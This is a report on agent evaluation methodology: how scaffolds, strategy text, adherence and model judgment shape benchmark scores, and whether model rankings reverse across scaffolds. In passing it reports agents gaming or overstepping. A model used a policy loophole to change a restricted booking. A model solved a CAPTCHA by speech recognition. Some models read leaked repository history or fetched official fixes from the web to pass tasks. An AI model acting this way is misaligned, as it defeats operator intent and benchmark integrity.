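# Separating Scaffold, Instruction-Following and Model Judgment in Agent Evaluations

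## What produces an agent's benchmark score?

An AI agent is a language model running inside a software loop that lets it act on things outside itself, such as a code repository, a web browser or a shop's order database. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the results, and an agent's score is usually the share of tasks it completes. Leaderboards tend to print that score beside the name of a model, but much of how an agent works through a task comes from code and instructions that people wrote.

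Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives definitions that fit most of the field. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and a trial is one attempt at it. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the attempt. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end, which can differ from what the agent reports. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

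A scaffold is the software that runs a model as an agent. Many sources call it a "harness", but that word also has an older use, for the program that assigns the tasks and collects the scores. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, distinguishes the two by timing, with the scaffold acting during the task and the evaluation harness after it. An agent system is one model running in one scaffold.

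### The agent loop

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs a typical agent loop, which Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The scaffold first builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of the file permissions, the current folder and the user's message. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests one, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model sends a message with no tool call, which ends the turn. When the accumulated text passes a certain length, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version, so the model's record of its own earlier steps also depends on the scaffold. Agent loops can also end because of an error or a maximum number of turns, which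 OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists among the common exit conditions.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, put the same loop into symbols. Let $s_t$ be the state of the run at step $t$: the history, the files, the remaining budget. From this state the scaffold's procedure $C_h$ builds the context,

$$c_t = C_h(s_t),$$

which is all that the model $m$ has to go on. The model then proposes an action,

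$$a_t \sim \pi_m(c_t),$$

where $\pi_m$ stands for the spread of responses that the model might give. The tilde marks a random draw from that spread, so the same context can produce different actions on different runs. A second procedure of the scaffold, $U_h$, carries out the action, collects the observation $o_t$ and updates the state:

$$(s_{t+1}, o_t) \sim U_h(s_t, a_t).$$

The cycle repeats until a stopping rule $T_h$ ends the run. Everything with the subscript $h$ belongs to the scaffold, and the model acts at only one step of the cycle.

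*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single model response may lead to no executed action or to several, because the scaffold controls approvals and retries. The paper treats the environment and the success criteria as separate from the scaffold, and these also affect the score. In τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline under a written policy, and the grader compares the final database with a goal state. The *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks, on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys. (Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since incorporated corrections from users.) The simulated customer is also a language model, and the research group Epoch AI warns that the choice of this model can change the score noticeably.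 A careful comparison keeps the environment, the success criteria and the simulated customer fixed, but it must still establish what happened inside the agent's loop.

### Four sources of success

Part of a success may come from the scaffold's code, which can repeat a call that timed out, reject a malformed one or submit the finished file. Part may come from strategy text, which is human-written guidance on how to do the task, such as a plan, a playbook or a company policy. Good guidance helps little if the model ignores it, so adherence, the degree to which the agent's actions match the text, is separate from the quality of the text. No text covers every case, and the model's judgment is the quality of the choices it makes for itself in the cases the text leaves out.

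One of de Macedo's conditions for a scaffold is useful for distinguishing it from strategy text. A scaffold must contain at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. For example, a spending limit in the payment software holds whatever the model does, while the same limit in a policy document works only if the model reads it and complies.

Refund handling illustrates all four at once. OpenAI names refund approval as an example of work that involves judgment and exceptions, and Anthropic sketches a test for a support agent whose refunds may not exceed 100. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. Its code retries any failed database call up to three times. Its written policy tells the agent to refund the price paid for faulty goods, up to 100 dollars per order. A customer writes in about a broken pair of headphones that cost 80 dollars, and she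 wants 120 because of the trouble. The headphones were a gift, bought with someone else's card, and the policy doesn't mention gifts.

| What happens | What decides it |
|---|---|
| The order lookup times out, and the code repeats it until it works | The scaffold |
| The customer asks for 120 dollars, and the model offers 80 | The strategy text supplies the rule; adherence settles whether the model keeps to it |
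| The money could go to the buyer's card, to the customer or into store credit, or a supervisor could take over; the model picks one | The model's judgment |
| The model writes a refund call with the right order number and amount | Plain skill at carrying out an action |
| The model sends a closing message with no tool call, and the run ends | The scaffold's stopping rule, which the model's message triggers |

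A grader that checks only the final database turns all five rows into one pass or one fail.

The right-hand column is specific to this shop, and small changes to the setup would alter it. Without the retry code, the model would get the error message and have to decide whether to try again. If the payment software enforced the 100-dollar limit, the model could not overpay even if it had never read the policy. If the instructions included a sentence about gifts, the gift case would test instruction-following instead of judgment. OpenAI's guide advises developers to make this last kind of change by writing common edge cases into the instructions. In τ-bench, by Yao and colleagues, the tools' code enforces some rules, while others appear only in the policy text. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) goes further and lets the experimenter control the ownership of execution-critical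 decisions (whether to retry, skip or submit).

Real benchmarks contain unstated cases, sometimes to the surprise of the people who wrote them. In τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the airline does not allow changes to basic economy bookings, and the grader accepted only a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, noticed that the policy let any passenger change cabin and let passengers in higher cabins change flights, so it upgraded the customer first and then moved the flights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents this as an insightful and legitimate solution that the benchmark marked as a failure. Anthropic's system card, the technical report on the same model, is less favourable and describes a path to an outcome that the policy was designed to prevent. The behaviour stopped when Anthropic's testers added wording that the policy was intended to rule out every route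 to a modification. Whether the original choice was good judgment depends on what the airline wanted, which the policy did not make clear.

Anthropic made a version of the airline section that addressed the loopholes and other faults in the tasks and grading. Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, and that of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 70% to 77.4%. The gap between the two models grew from almost nothing to about ten points.

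### Where the sources blur

The system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, is part of the scaffold because the scaffold delivers it, but its content is strategy text. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts system and task prompts as harness components. According to *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), τ-bench's code inserts the airline's policy word for word as the system prompt. When Wang and colleagues compare scaffolds, they run each one as released, with its own prompts, retry rules and stopping rules. That is a sensible way to compare products, but a "harness effect" in such a study includes the effect of any advice the makers wrote into the scaffold.

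Switching only the model can also change the prompt. Codex ships with instructions written for particular models, and Bolin notes that this part of the prompt changes with the model. Two models run "in Codex" on default settings may therefore be working from different strategy instructions. For the τ2-bench scores above, Anthropic also ran its models with a prompt addendum aimed at their known failure modes.

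The worst case on record is probably a scaffold that contained test answers. In December 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard announced on its *TAU-bench Airline* page that it had removed a "few-shot" agent, which shows the model worked examples before it starts, because the examples file included items from the test set. No one could have detected this problem from the scores alone.

Skill at carrying out an action is a factor in all four sources. A model can correctly decide to send the 80 dollars to the buyer's card and then mistype the order number. A pass-or-fail grader scores this the same as a bad decision. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes the problem for weak models in its least supportive scaffold, where the model must also copy out the cleaned records, so one score combines wrong decisions with copying errors. Any test of judgment or adherence needs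 to check that the model could have carried out the right choice if it had made it.

### Main effects and interactions

People usually measure how much each source matters by how much of the variance in scores it explains. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, so it measures how widely they spread. The following example uses two models and two scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the percentages from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for a short version of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The averages are calculated from those percentages.

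| | SWE-Agent scaffold | HAL Generalist scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 34 | 51 |
| GPT-5 Medium | 46 | 12 | 29 |
| Average | 57 | 23 | 40 |

Sonnet's average is 11 points above the overall average of 40 and GPT-5's is 11 below, which is the main effect of the model. SWE-Agent's average is 17 points above and HAL Generalist's is 17 below, which is the main effect of the scaffold. Adding both effects to the overall average gives each of the four scores exactly. For example, Sonnet in SWE-Agent scores 40 + 11 + 17 = 68. The variance of the four scores is 410, of which the scaffold accounts for 289 (about 70%) and the model for 121 (about 30%).

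The scaffold affects the score more than twice as much as the model does, but it doesn't change the ranking. Sonnet leads by 22 points in both columns. A main effect of the scaffold, however large, raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount.

An interaction can change how models rank from one scaffold to another. It is the part of a result that is specific to one combination of model and scaffold and that the average effects do not predict. Suppose that GPT-5 had scored 40 in HAL Generalist instead of 12. It would lead by 6 points there but still trail by 22 in the other scaffold. The overall average would be 47, the main effects would shrink to 4 points for the model and 10 for the scaffold, and each score would be 7 points away from what those effects predict. Of a total variance of 165, the model would account for 16, the scaffold for 100 and the interaction for 49. The scaffold's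 share would be 61% without the interaction, or 90% under Wang and colleagues' definition of "harness share", which includes it. Both figures are correct, so a reader who compares shares across studies has to check which one each study reports.

An interaction between model and setup can change the gap between two models without changing their ranking. On FigQA, a test of reading figures from biology papers, Anthropic gave its models an image-cropping tool and a budget for reasoning. Opus 4.5 rose from 54.9% to 69.2% and Sonnet 4.5 from 52.3% to 63.7%, so the stronger model gained 2.9 points more. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that stronger models make better use of tools and reasoning. That may well be right, but the tool and the reasoning budget were added together, so their effects can't be separated.

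Gaps of that size could also be due to chance. Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is) for an open-weight OpenAI model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. With only one run per cell, researchers can't distinguish an interaction from chance, so studies of this kind repeat every combination and count run-to-run variation as a separate component. The shares also depend on which models are in the table. Adding a much weaker third model to the one above would increase the model's share, even though the scaffolds are the same.

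### Claims about models and claims about agent systems

The table directly supports the claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-Agent solved 68% of these tasks, which is about an agent system. Saying that Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better at software repair than GPT-5 is a claim about the model, and it implies a prediction about scaffolds nobody has tried yet. Two columns are weak evidence for that prediction, even when they agree.

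In their position paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that readers take the same score as a property of the model, a measure of the field's progress on a benchmark, and a property of the agent, and that only the last reading is well defined. This seems slightly too strict, because by their own account a ranking can count as a property of the models when the interaction between model and scaffold is small relative to the model effect. They doubt that it is small for long tasks and closely matched models, but that is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between benchmarks. Running every model in one fixed scaffold does not settle the question, because it ranks the models only under that scaffold. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models and the leading products to find out what is possible at the frontier.

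A claim about the system as a whole is enough for a shop that buys the refund agent as a finished package. The shop needs to know more once it rewrites the policy or runs a newer model with the same code.

Published tables often list results for models next to results for whole systems. For WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, Anthropic's system card lists Opus 4.5 at 65.3% with general-purpose prompts and Claude Code + GBOX, a system that uses several agents and prompts written for the specific websites, at 68.0%. Anthropic adds that the architectures differ too much for a direct comparison. The 2.7-point lead is a valid result about the systems, but it gives no reason to prefer one model to another, because the scaffold and prompts differed and other things may have too.

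## Does the ranking of models change when the scaffold changes?

Changing the scaffold can change the ranking of models, mostly among those whose scores are already close. It often moves a model's score by ten points or more, but this can happen without changing the ranking. Showing that two models swap places takes at least four scores, one for each model in each of two scaffolds. Several of the most quoted cases have only two scores, and few of those with four include enough repeated runs to rule out chance.

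### The best-known cases

SWE-bench Pro is a set of software-repair tasks from the data company Scale AI. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in Scale's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. They took both figures from a web page by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. The lower figure comes from Scale's own run on the 731 public tasks, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. Quesma (2026), another company, labels the higher figure as self-reported in a chart from April 2026 but does not say who ran the test.

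*Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports Augment Code's results for the same model and benchmark. Augment Code's agent, Auggie, competes with Claude Code.

| Scaffold | Who ran it | Opus 4.5 score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | Scale AI | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | Augment Code | 49.8% |
| Cursor | Augment Code | 50.2% |
| Auggie | Augment Code | 51.8% |
| Claude Code | Unnamed, self-reported | 55.4% |

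The two Claude Code rows are 5.6 points apart, which is more than half of the 9.5-point gap that Zhang and colleagues attribute to the scaffold. Augment had a commercial reason to want a low score for Claude Code, and whoever reported 55.4% may have had a reason to want a high one. The scaffold probably matters here, but by less than the 9.5-point gap suggests. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the six leading models in Scale's scaffold were only 4.9 points apart at the time, so changing the scaffold could move one model's score by more than the gap between first and sixth. That is a fair point about scores, but finding out whether the order changes would require running the other five models in Claude Code as well.

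Zhang and colleagues do claim that MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 changed order on the same benchmark when WarpGrep was added. WarpGrep is a second model that searches the code and passes only the relevant passages to the main one. The numbers come from internal runs in March 2026 by Morph, which makes WarpGrep. Morph reports that the tool added between 2.1 and 2.2 points to every model tested. If both models used it, the gap between them moved by about 0.1 points, and one task out of 731 is worth 0.14 points. The reversal is therefore weak evidence, because it either depended on roughly one task or compared MiniMax with WarpGrep to Claude without it.

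The score gaps on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard come from Princeton's own runs. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues say the leaderboard typically pairs a scaffold made for the benchmark with a general-purpose one. Besides the 34-point drops already described for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Medium, the score of o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, differed by nearly 48 points between scaffolds on the same tasks. These are some of the largest scaffold effects on record, but Sonnet scored higher than GPT-5 with both scaffolds.

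Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold shifts scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. In the newsletter that gives these figures, Epoch AI does not name the scaffolds or who ran them. It refers readers to its longer review of the benchmark, which concludes that the scaffold determines performance as much as the model's raw capability does. Even if the same switch caused both the 11-point and the 15-point difference, it would have changed the gap between the two models by only four points.

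Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, which does have the scores needed to test for reversals. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 (from the Chinese lab Z.ai) in three scaffolds of increasing complexity, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with two runs each. GPT came first in the simplest scaffold, Kimi in the middle one and GLM in the fullest. They count six reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a lead of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200. In the largest reversal, Kimi goes from 2.5 points ahead of GLM to 5 points behind. They chose the three models because a public leaderboard had them nearly tied, so some changes in order would be likely even if the scaffold had no effect on the ranking.

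### Controlled comparisons

The clearest reversal is in *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study that tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. It ran five models in each of four scaffolds, plus Codex with OpenAI's model and Claude Code with Anthropic's, on three benchmarks. Among the four scaffolds, PI gives the model four basic tools and little else, while DeepSeek Harness comes with 26. The table shows how many of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 the two leading models solved.

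| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | Claude by 5 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | GPT by 8 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | GPT by 11 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | GPT by 19 |

There are no repeated runs from which to measure chance variation directly. A rough calculation that treats every result as an independent draw suggests that Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be luck, while GPT's 19-task lead in PI is unlikely to be. The difference between the models shifts by 24 tasks between those two scaffolds, which is about three times the standard error of that shift. This is the most extreme contrast in a large table, so the true shift is probably smaller. There is good evidence that these scaffolds affect the two models very differently, but weaker evidence that Claude is really ahead in any of them.

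The other three models stayed within a narrower range on Terminal-Bench 4. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth and DeepSeek V4 Pro fifth in all four scaffolds. On ALE-CLI, a benchmark of professional work, GPT led Claude in all four, but Kimi ranked last in OpenHands, at 39.2%, and second in openJiuwen, at 54.9%. A large gap can evidently close depending on how well a scaffold suits a particular model.

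*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, GPT-5.5 second and Kimi K2.7-Code third in every scaffold it tested. It used 36 long research and engineering tasks, such as making a program faster, with time limits of two to twelve hours, and scored each result from 0 to 1 relative to an expert's solution. Each model ran three times per task in Claude Code, in its vendor's own scaffold and in the open-source OpenCode. Claude Code is the vendor's scaffold for Opus, so Opus was tested in only two scaffolds. The ranking was the same on the average of three runs and on the best of three. Switching from Claude Code to another scaffold raised GPT's average by at most 0.019 and Kimi's by at most 0.055, while Opus led GPT by 0.076 in Claude Code. The best-of-three scores hardly changed, and the paper concludes that the scaffold mainly affected how consistent the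 models were.

Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) also found a stable ranking, though with only two models and 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus beat MiniMax M2.5 in Goose (48% to 38%), OpenCode (50% to 46%) and OpenHands (50% to 46%). Changing the scaffold changed a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the 8-point difference came close to statistical significance. The paper's breakdown of failures implies slightly different pass rates, by up to 4 points, but Qwen still leads in all three scaffolds.

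Token use varied far more (tokens are the short pieces of text that vendors charge for). With either model, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The number of turns was similar, so the difference came from the amount of text in each turn, and perhaps partly from how each scaffold counts tokens. The difference in cost may be smaller, because most of the text is history that the scaffold resends at every step, and vendors charge much less for text they have already stored.

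In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Their study is the best guide to how much outcomes vary by chance, because they also repeated runs with nothing changed. Swapping the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning an unchanged setup, while swapping the model changed 26%. At list prices, the most expensive scaffold cost between 1.03 and 4 times as much as the cheapest, depending on the model.

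Liu and Han compared scaffolds, but their results can also be read as rankings of models. Claude Opus 5.5 came first and the small Qwen3.6-35B-A3B came last in all three scaffolds. The order of two models between them depended on the scaffold. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 tasks in both of its OpenCode runs, while Tencent's HY4-Preview solved 21 and 24. In mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek solved 21 and 20, while HY4 solved 26 and 24. The reversal held in both runs, but the set of tasks was small and the two models were similar in strength. On 445 easier tasks, the four models that Liu and Han tested kept the same order in every scaffold. They also cite a pre-registered study by Starace, which found a significant interaction between model and scaffold on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants.

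### Why a scaffold suits one model and not another

Li, Zhou and colleagues looked for the reasons results differed between scaffolds by comparing matched runs, in which the same model tried the same task in OpenHands and in PI. They examined 192 points where something had visibly gone wrong, and in 180 of them the model began to respond without prompting from the scaffold. Most of the difference between scaffolds came from whether the model received usable information about the failure and whether the run continued long enough for it to act.

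Tool format is one reason a model can do worse in one scaffold than in another. Kimi K3 often tried to edit files in OpenHands without supplying the new content, which the tool requires. OpenHands ends a run when a model repeats the same failing action. It ended 55 runs this way, 48 of them because of Kimi's incomplete edits, and only one of those 48 scored above zero. Kimi avoided the problem in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing. On one payments task, OpenHands ended the run after Kimi had finished its design but before it had written any code. The same design passed in PI and openJiuwen.

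Error feedback matters in a similar way. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so a command that hangs produces no message. On two of the benchmarks, 34 PI runs got stuck this way. In one matched case, Kimi started the image editor GIMP with a script that had no quit command. PI waited until the 40-minute deadline, and the run failed. In openJiuwen, the same mistake produced a timeout message after 300 seconds. Kimi then worked out what was wrong, found that the image had already been saved, checked it and passed. A scaffold's lack of safeguards does little harm if the model supplies its own. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limit on more than half of its commands in PI, and it got its best scores there on two of the three benchmarks.

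Stopping rules can matter just as much. Vendors limit the length of a single response, and scaffolds differ in what they do when a response reaches the limit. PI ends the run, while openJiuwen asks the model to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero. Liu and Han found a similar problem with Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. OpenCode does not continue a response that has been cut off, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. When they raised the limit and retried the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is consistent with this explanation but not statistically significant.

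However, users would not always want the model to carry on. In one task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, and asked the user to complete it. In two scaffolds, the run ended there and scored 0. The openJiuwen scaffold twice sent a standard message to continue with the task, and the model then used speech-recognition software to solve the audio version of the test and scored 1. The higher score reflects the scaffold's repeated messages, and many companies would prefer the behaviour that scored 0.

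The evidence is mixed on whether models do best in their maker's own scaffold, which they may have been trained to use. In Li, Zhou and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but scored 7.9 points higher in OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4. GPT-6 Astra never did best in Codex.

The answer may depend partly on which version of a model is tested. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, tested the ordinary GPT-5 in Codex. Its author thought that GPT-5-Codex, the variant made for that product, might use the scaffold much better, though probably not well enough to more than double the length of task it could handle. Training for one scaffold can also make a model perform worse in another. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's runs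 lost up to 29 points in another, while the untuned models varied far less.

### Do better models need less scaffolding?

On ordinary software repair, fuller scaffolds seem to help stronger models less. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared paired results for fuller scaffolds and mini-SWE-agent from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. OpenHands added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. A stronger model leaves less room for improvement, but that explains only part of the decline, because OpenHands also recovered a smaller share of the tasks that each model failed in mini-SWE-agent, about 29% for the older model and about 16% for the newer one.

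Hu and colleagues then ran ten models themselves in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For the Qwen family, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points with the oldest model to 2.7 with the newest. The pattern was less regular for DeepSeek, where OpenCode barely helped the early DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle generations more, and was almost level with mini-SWE-agent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 34.3% to 33.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model has to reach a certain level before it can benefit from a complicated scaffold, and that a strong enough model can manage without one.

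The pattern reversed on less familiar tasks. On ProgramBench, which asks an agent to write a whole program from scratch, only the newest models gained consistently from OpenCode. Results were similar on GitTaskBench, where the agent has to work out how to use an existing repository for a loosely specified job. The authors suggest this may be because the tasks are difficult and open-ended, and possibly also because vendors have trained their models heavily on SWE-bench-style repairs.

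Adding components to a scaffold does not always improve results, even for strong models. Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested each on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. With Qwen3.7-Max, a set of file tools raised the score by 4.6 points and specialised helper agents raised it by 5.9, while compressing the history lowered it by 4.9. The effects went in the same direction for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek was 2.3 points ahead of Qwen in mini-SWE-agent and 0.4 ahead in Claude Code, so a nine-point improvement from the scaffold narrowed the gap but did not change the ranking.

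Zhang and colleagues argue that better models won't make the problem go away, because a model can't recover from an error that the scaffold never shows it. They also argue that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code as its models improved, rather than removing them. The PI runs that hung on a command support the point about unseen errors. Still, the results on repair tasks suggest that rankings on a mature benchmark may become less sensitive to the scaffold, while rankings on new and harder benchmarks could remain quite sensitive.

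### Noise that looks like a reversal

Two models a few points apart will sometimes swap places when the same evaluation is rerun. Liu and Han cite ten identical reruns by Bjarnason and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified, in which scores varied by as much as 6 points. In Liu and Han's own data for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, the three scaffolds finished within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode. That difference was statistically significant within that run, so anyone who had done only the second run would have reported a scaffold effect. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

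Small task sets make this worse. According to Liu and Han, a comparison on 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it detects a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

Hardware can also change scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six sets of resource limits. The success rate was 6 points higher with no limits than with strict enforcement of the recommended ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes, and scores stayed within noise. Beyond that, the agent began to solve tasks it could not have solved before. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points.

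A memory limit can affect some models more than others, so it could make their ranking appear to reverse. One task in Anthropic's test requires fitting a statistical network. Some models start by installing a large set of data-science libraries and run out of memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory. If two teams run the same models in different scaffolds on different machines, the effect of a memory limit will look like an effect of the scaffold. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the configurations are documented and matched.

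Problems with the connection to the model can also distort results. Epoch AI found that some companies that host open models return cut-off or empty responses, and that the problem is worst for newer models. MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own programming interface and the standard one. In a study by Li, Zhou and colleagues, connection errors cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in PI on Terminal-Bench 4. They scored these runs as failures and attributed them to how well the scaffold copes with interruptions. That is defensible when comparing products, but the failures are poor evidence that Kimi and PI work badly together.

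Some scaffolds also make it easier for models to find the answers. Morph describes a report from March 2026 that SWE-bench Pro's containers held the full history of each repository, including the correct fix. SWE-Agent hid this history from the model, but mini-SWE-agent did not. According to the report, Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this in 21 of 100 tasks. Liu and Han had to discard their early runs because DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the official fix from the web in 71% of their attempts.

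### One scaffold, the best scaffold or disclosure

Many evaluators run every model in one common scaffold. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, used Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line. Epoch AI suggests mini-SWE-agent, because customising a scaffold for each model invites tuning to the benchmark. A common scaffold is also cheap and gives every model the same tools. The developer Simon Willison notes that SWE-bench's own leaderboard makes the comparison fair by using one system prompt for all models, but leaves out the quality of the scaffolds and prompts that people actually use.

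The stronger objection is that no scaffold is neutral. A Terminal-Bench 4 leaderboard would rank Claude Opus 5 first if it used OpenHands, but would rank GPT-6 Astra first, 30 points ahead of Claude, if it used PI. Supporters can answer that the order stayed the same in most of the other controlled comparisons, so the choice of scaffold matters mainly for close rivals and for the occasional model that works badly with a particular scaffold. That seems right, but people usually consult a leaderboard to compare close rivals.

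Models on the same leaderboard are also not always run in the same scaffold or with the same settings. According to Morph, the top three models on Scale's standardised board ran in mini-SWE-agent and the others in an earlier scaffold, and some entries had a limit of 50 turns while others had 250. Vals AI, an evaluation company, runs most of the models on its SWE-bench list in mini-SWE-agent but shows Composer 2.5 in Cursor's own scaffold. A scaffold can change over time too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page has a note about a significant upgrade in February 2026, so scores from before and after it come from different conditions.

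A second approach is to run each model in the scaffold where it does best. This is closer to what a careful buyer would do, and it doesn't penalize a model for a tool format it was never trained on. On Terminal-Bench 4, it would credit GPT with 38 tasks and Claude with 36, a near tie that may be a better summary than either single-scaffold ranking. However, the best of several noisy scores is too high on average, and the bias grows with the number of scaffolds tried. This favors a vendor that can afford to try fifty scaffolds over a small lab that tries two. The best scaffold also changed between benchmarks for four of the five models that Li, Zhou and colleagues tested, so the search would have to be repeated for each benchmark.

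Zhang and colleagues want disclosure above all. They propose a "Harness Card" to accompany every score, covering seven aspects of the scaffold:

- where the agent runs and its limits on steps and time
- the tools and their error messages
- how the scaffold builds and compresses the context
- the agent loop and its retry rules
- what it logs
- how it checks results
- what it needs permission to do

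For comparing models, they would accept either a fixed scaffold or a crossed design that runs at least two models in each of two scaffolds and counts how often the ranking reverses. They also suggest measuring, during the run, how often an agent recovers from an error and how many steps pass before information about an error reaches the model. Their own experiment did not include these measures.

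Disclosure takes little effort and would answer questions such as who ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and how. But a reader who knows that two models ran in different scaffolds still can't work out how they would have compared in the same one. Disclosure also doesn't stop a vendor from picking the scaffold that makes its model look best. The authors concede this and leave it to the research community to decide how to balance disclosure against fixed scaffolds.

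A crossed design shows whether the ranking changes with the scaffold, but it is expensive. Li, Yang and colleagues spent about $100,000 on model use for their whole evaluation, which tested only three of its seven models with other scaffolds. Liu and Han would have every reported difference between scaffolds checked with a rerun. Even with Zhang and colleagues' smallest design, that would require eight runs of the benchmark, while most leaderboards now do one or two.

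## Which decisions does the scaffold make for the model?

A crossed design can show that scores depend on the scaffold, but not which parts of the work the scaffold did. Sometimes the scaffold does the work that the benchmark is meant to test. For example, an agent may get credit for recovering from a failed request when a few lines of scaffold code repeated the request without involving the model.

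### The ownership condition

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* gives a condition for treating a score as evidence about a model. Let $D_{\text{claimed}}$ be the decisions that the benchmark claims to test, and $D_{\text{model}}$ the decisions that the scaffold leaves to the model. The condition is

$$D_{\text{claimed}} \subseteq D_{\text{model}},$$

which means that the model must make every decision the benchmark claims to test. Results from the refund shop, whose code retries failed calls, could show how well a model reads a refund policy but not how well it handles timeouts.

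If the condition fails, developers can either remove the code that makes the decisions, which returns them to the model, or keep the code and relabel the score as the performance of the agent system. Relabelling takes little work and is similar to what Zhang and colleagues do in their position paper when they ask for the scaffold to be disclosed with every score. Only removing the code yields new information about the model, but the score then describes a stripped-down agent that few companies would deploy.

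Even when the model makes a decision, the benchmark may not measure its judgment. If every model always retries, or if retrying and skipping lead to the same result, no number of runs will show which model has better judgment about retries. The audit therefore also requires that the action $A$ vary, $\operatorname{Var}(A) > 0$, and that at least two actions differ in their average result $Y$, $E[Y \mid A=a_1] \neq E[Y \mid A=a_2]$.

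The grader must also be valid, meaning that better work always gets a higher score. When the model makes the decisions and the grader is valid, a difference between two models' scores on identical tasks reflects a difference in what the models did.

### A script that kept up with the models

*ComtradeBench*, the benchmark under audit, comes from some of the same authors. An agent has to download trade records from a simulated data service, clean them and submit them. The service is designed to reject some requests, return server errors, repeat records and mix in summary rows that the agent should leave out. The benchmark generates all its data from a random seed, so the correct answer is always known.

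In the original results, a fixed script with no language model averaged 96.8 out of 100 over the ten tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi both averaged 97.5, with identical scores on every task, and the small Qwen2.5-7B averaged 97.2. GPT-5 (93.2) and Llama 3.3 70B (89.3) did worse than the script. Both lost the most points on a task where faults increase as the agent makes progress, though Llama scored 18.7 on it in one run and above 94 in two others.

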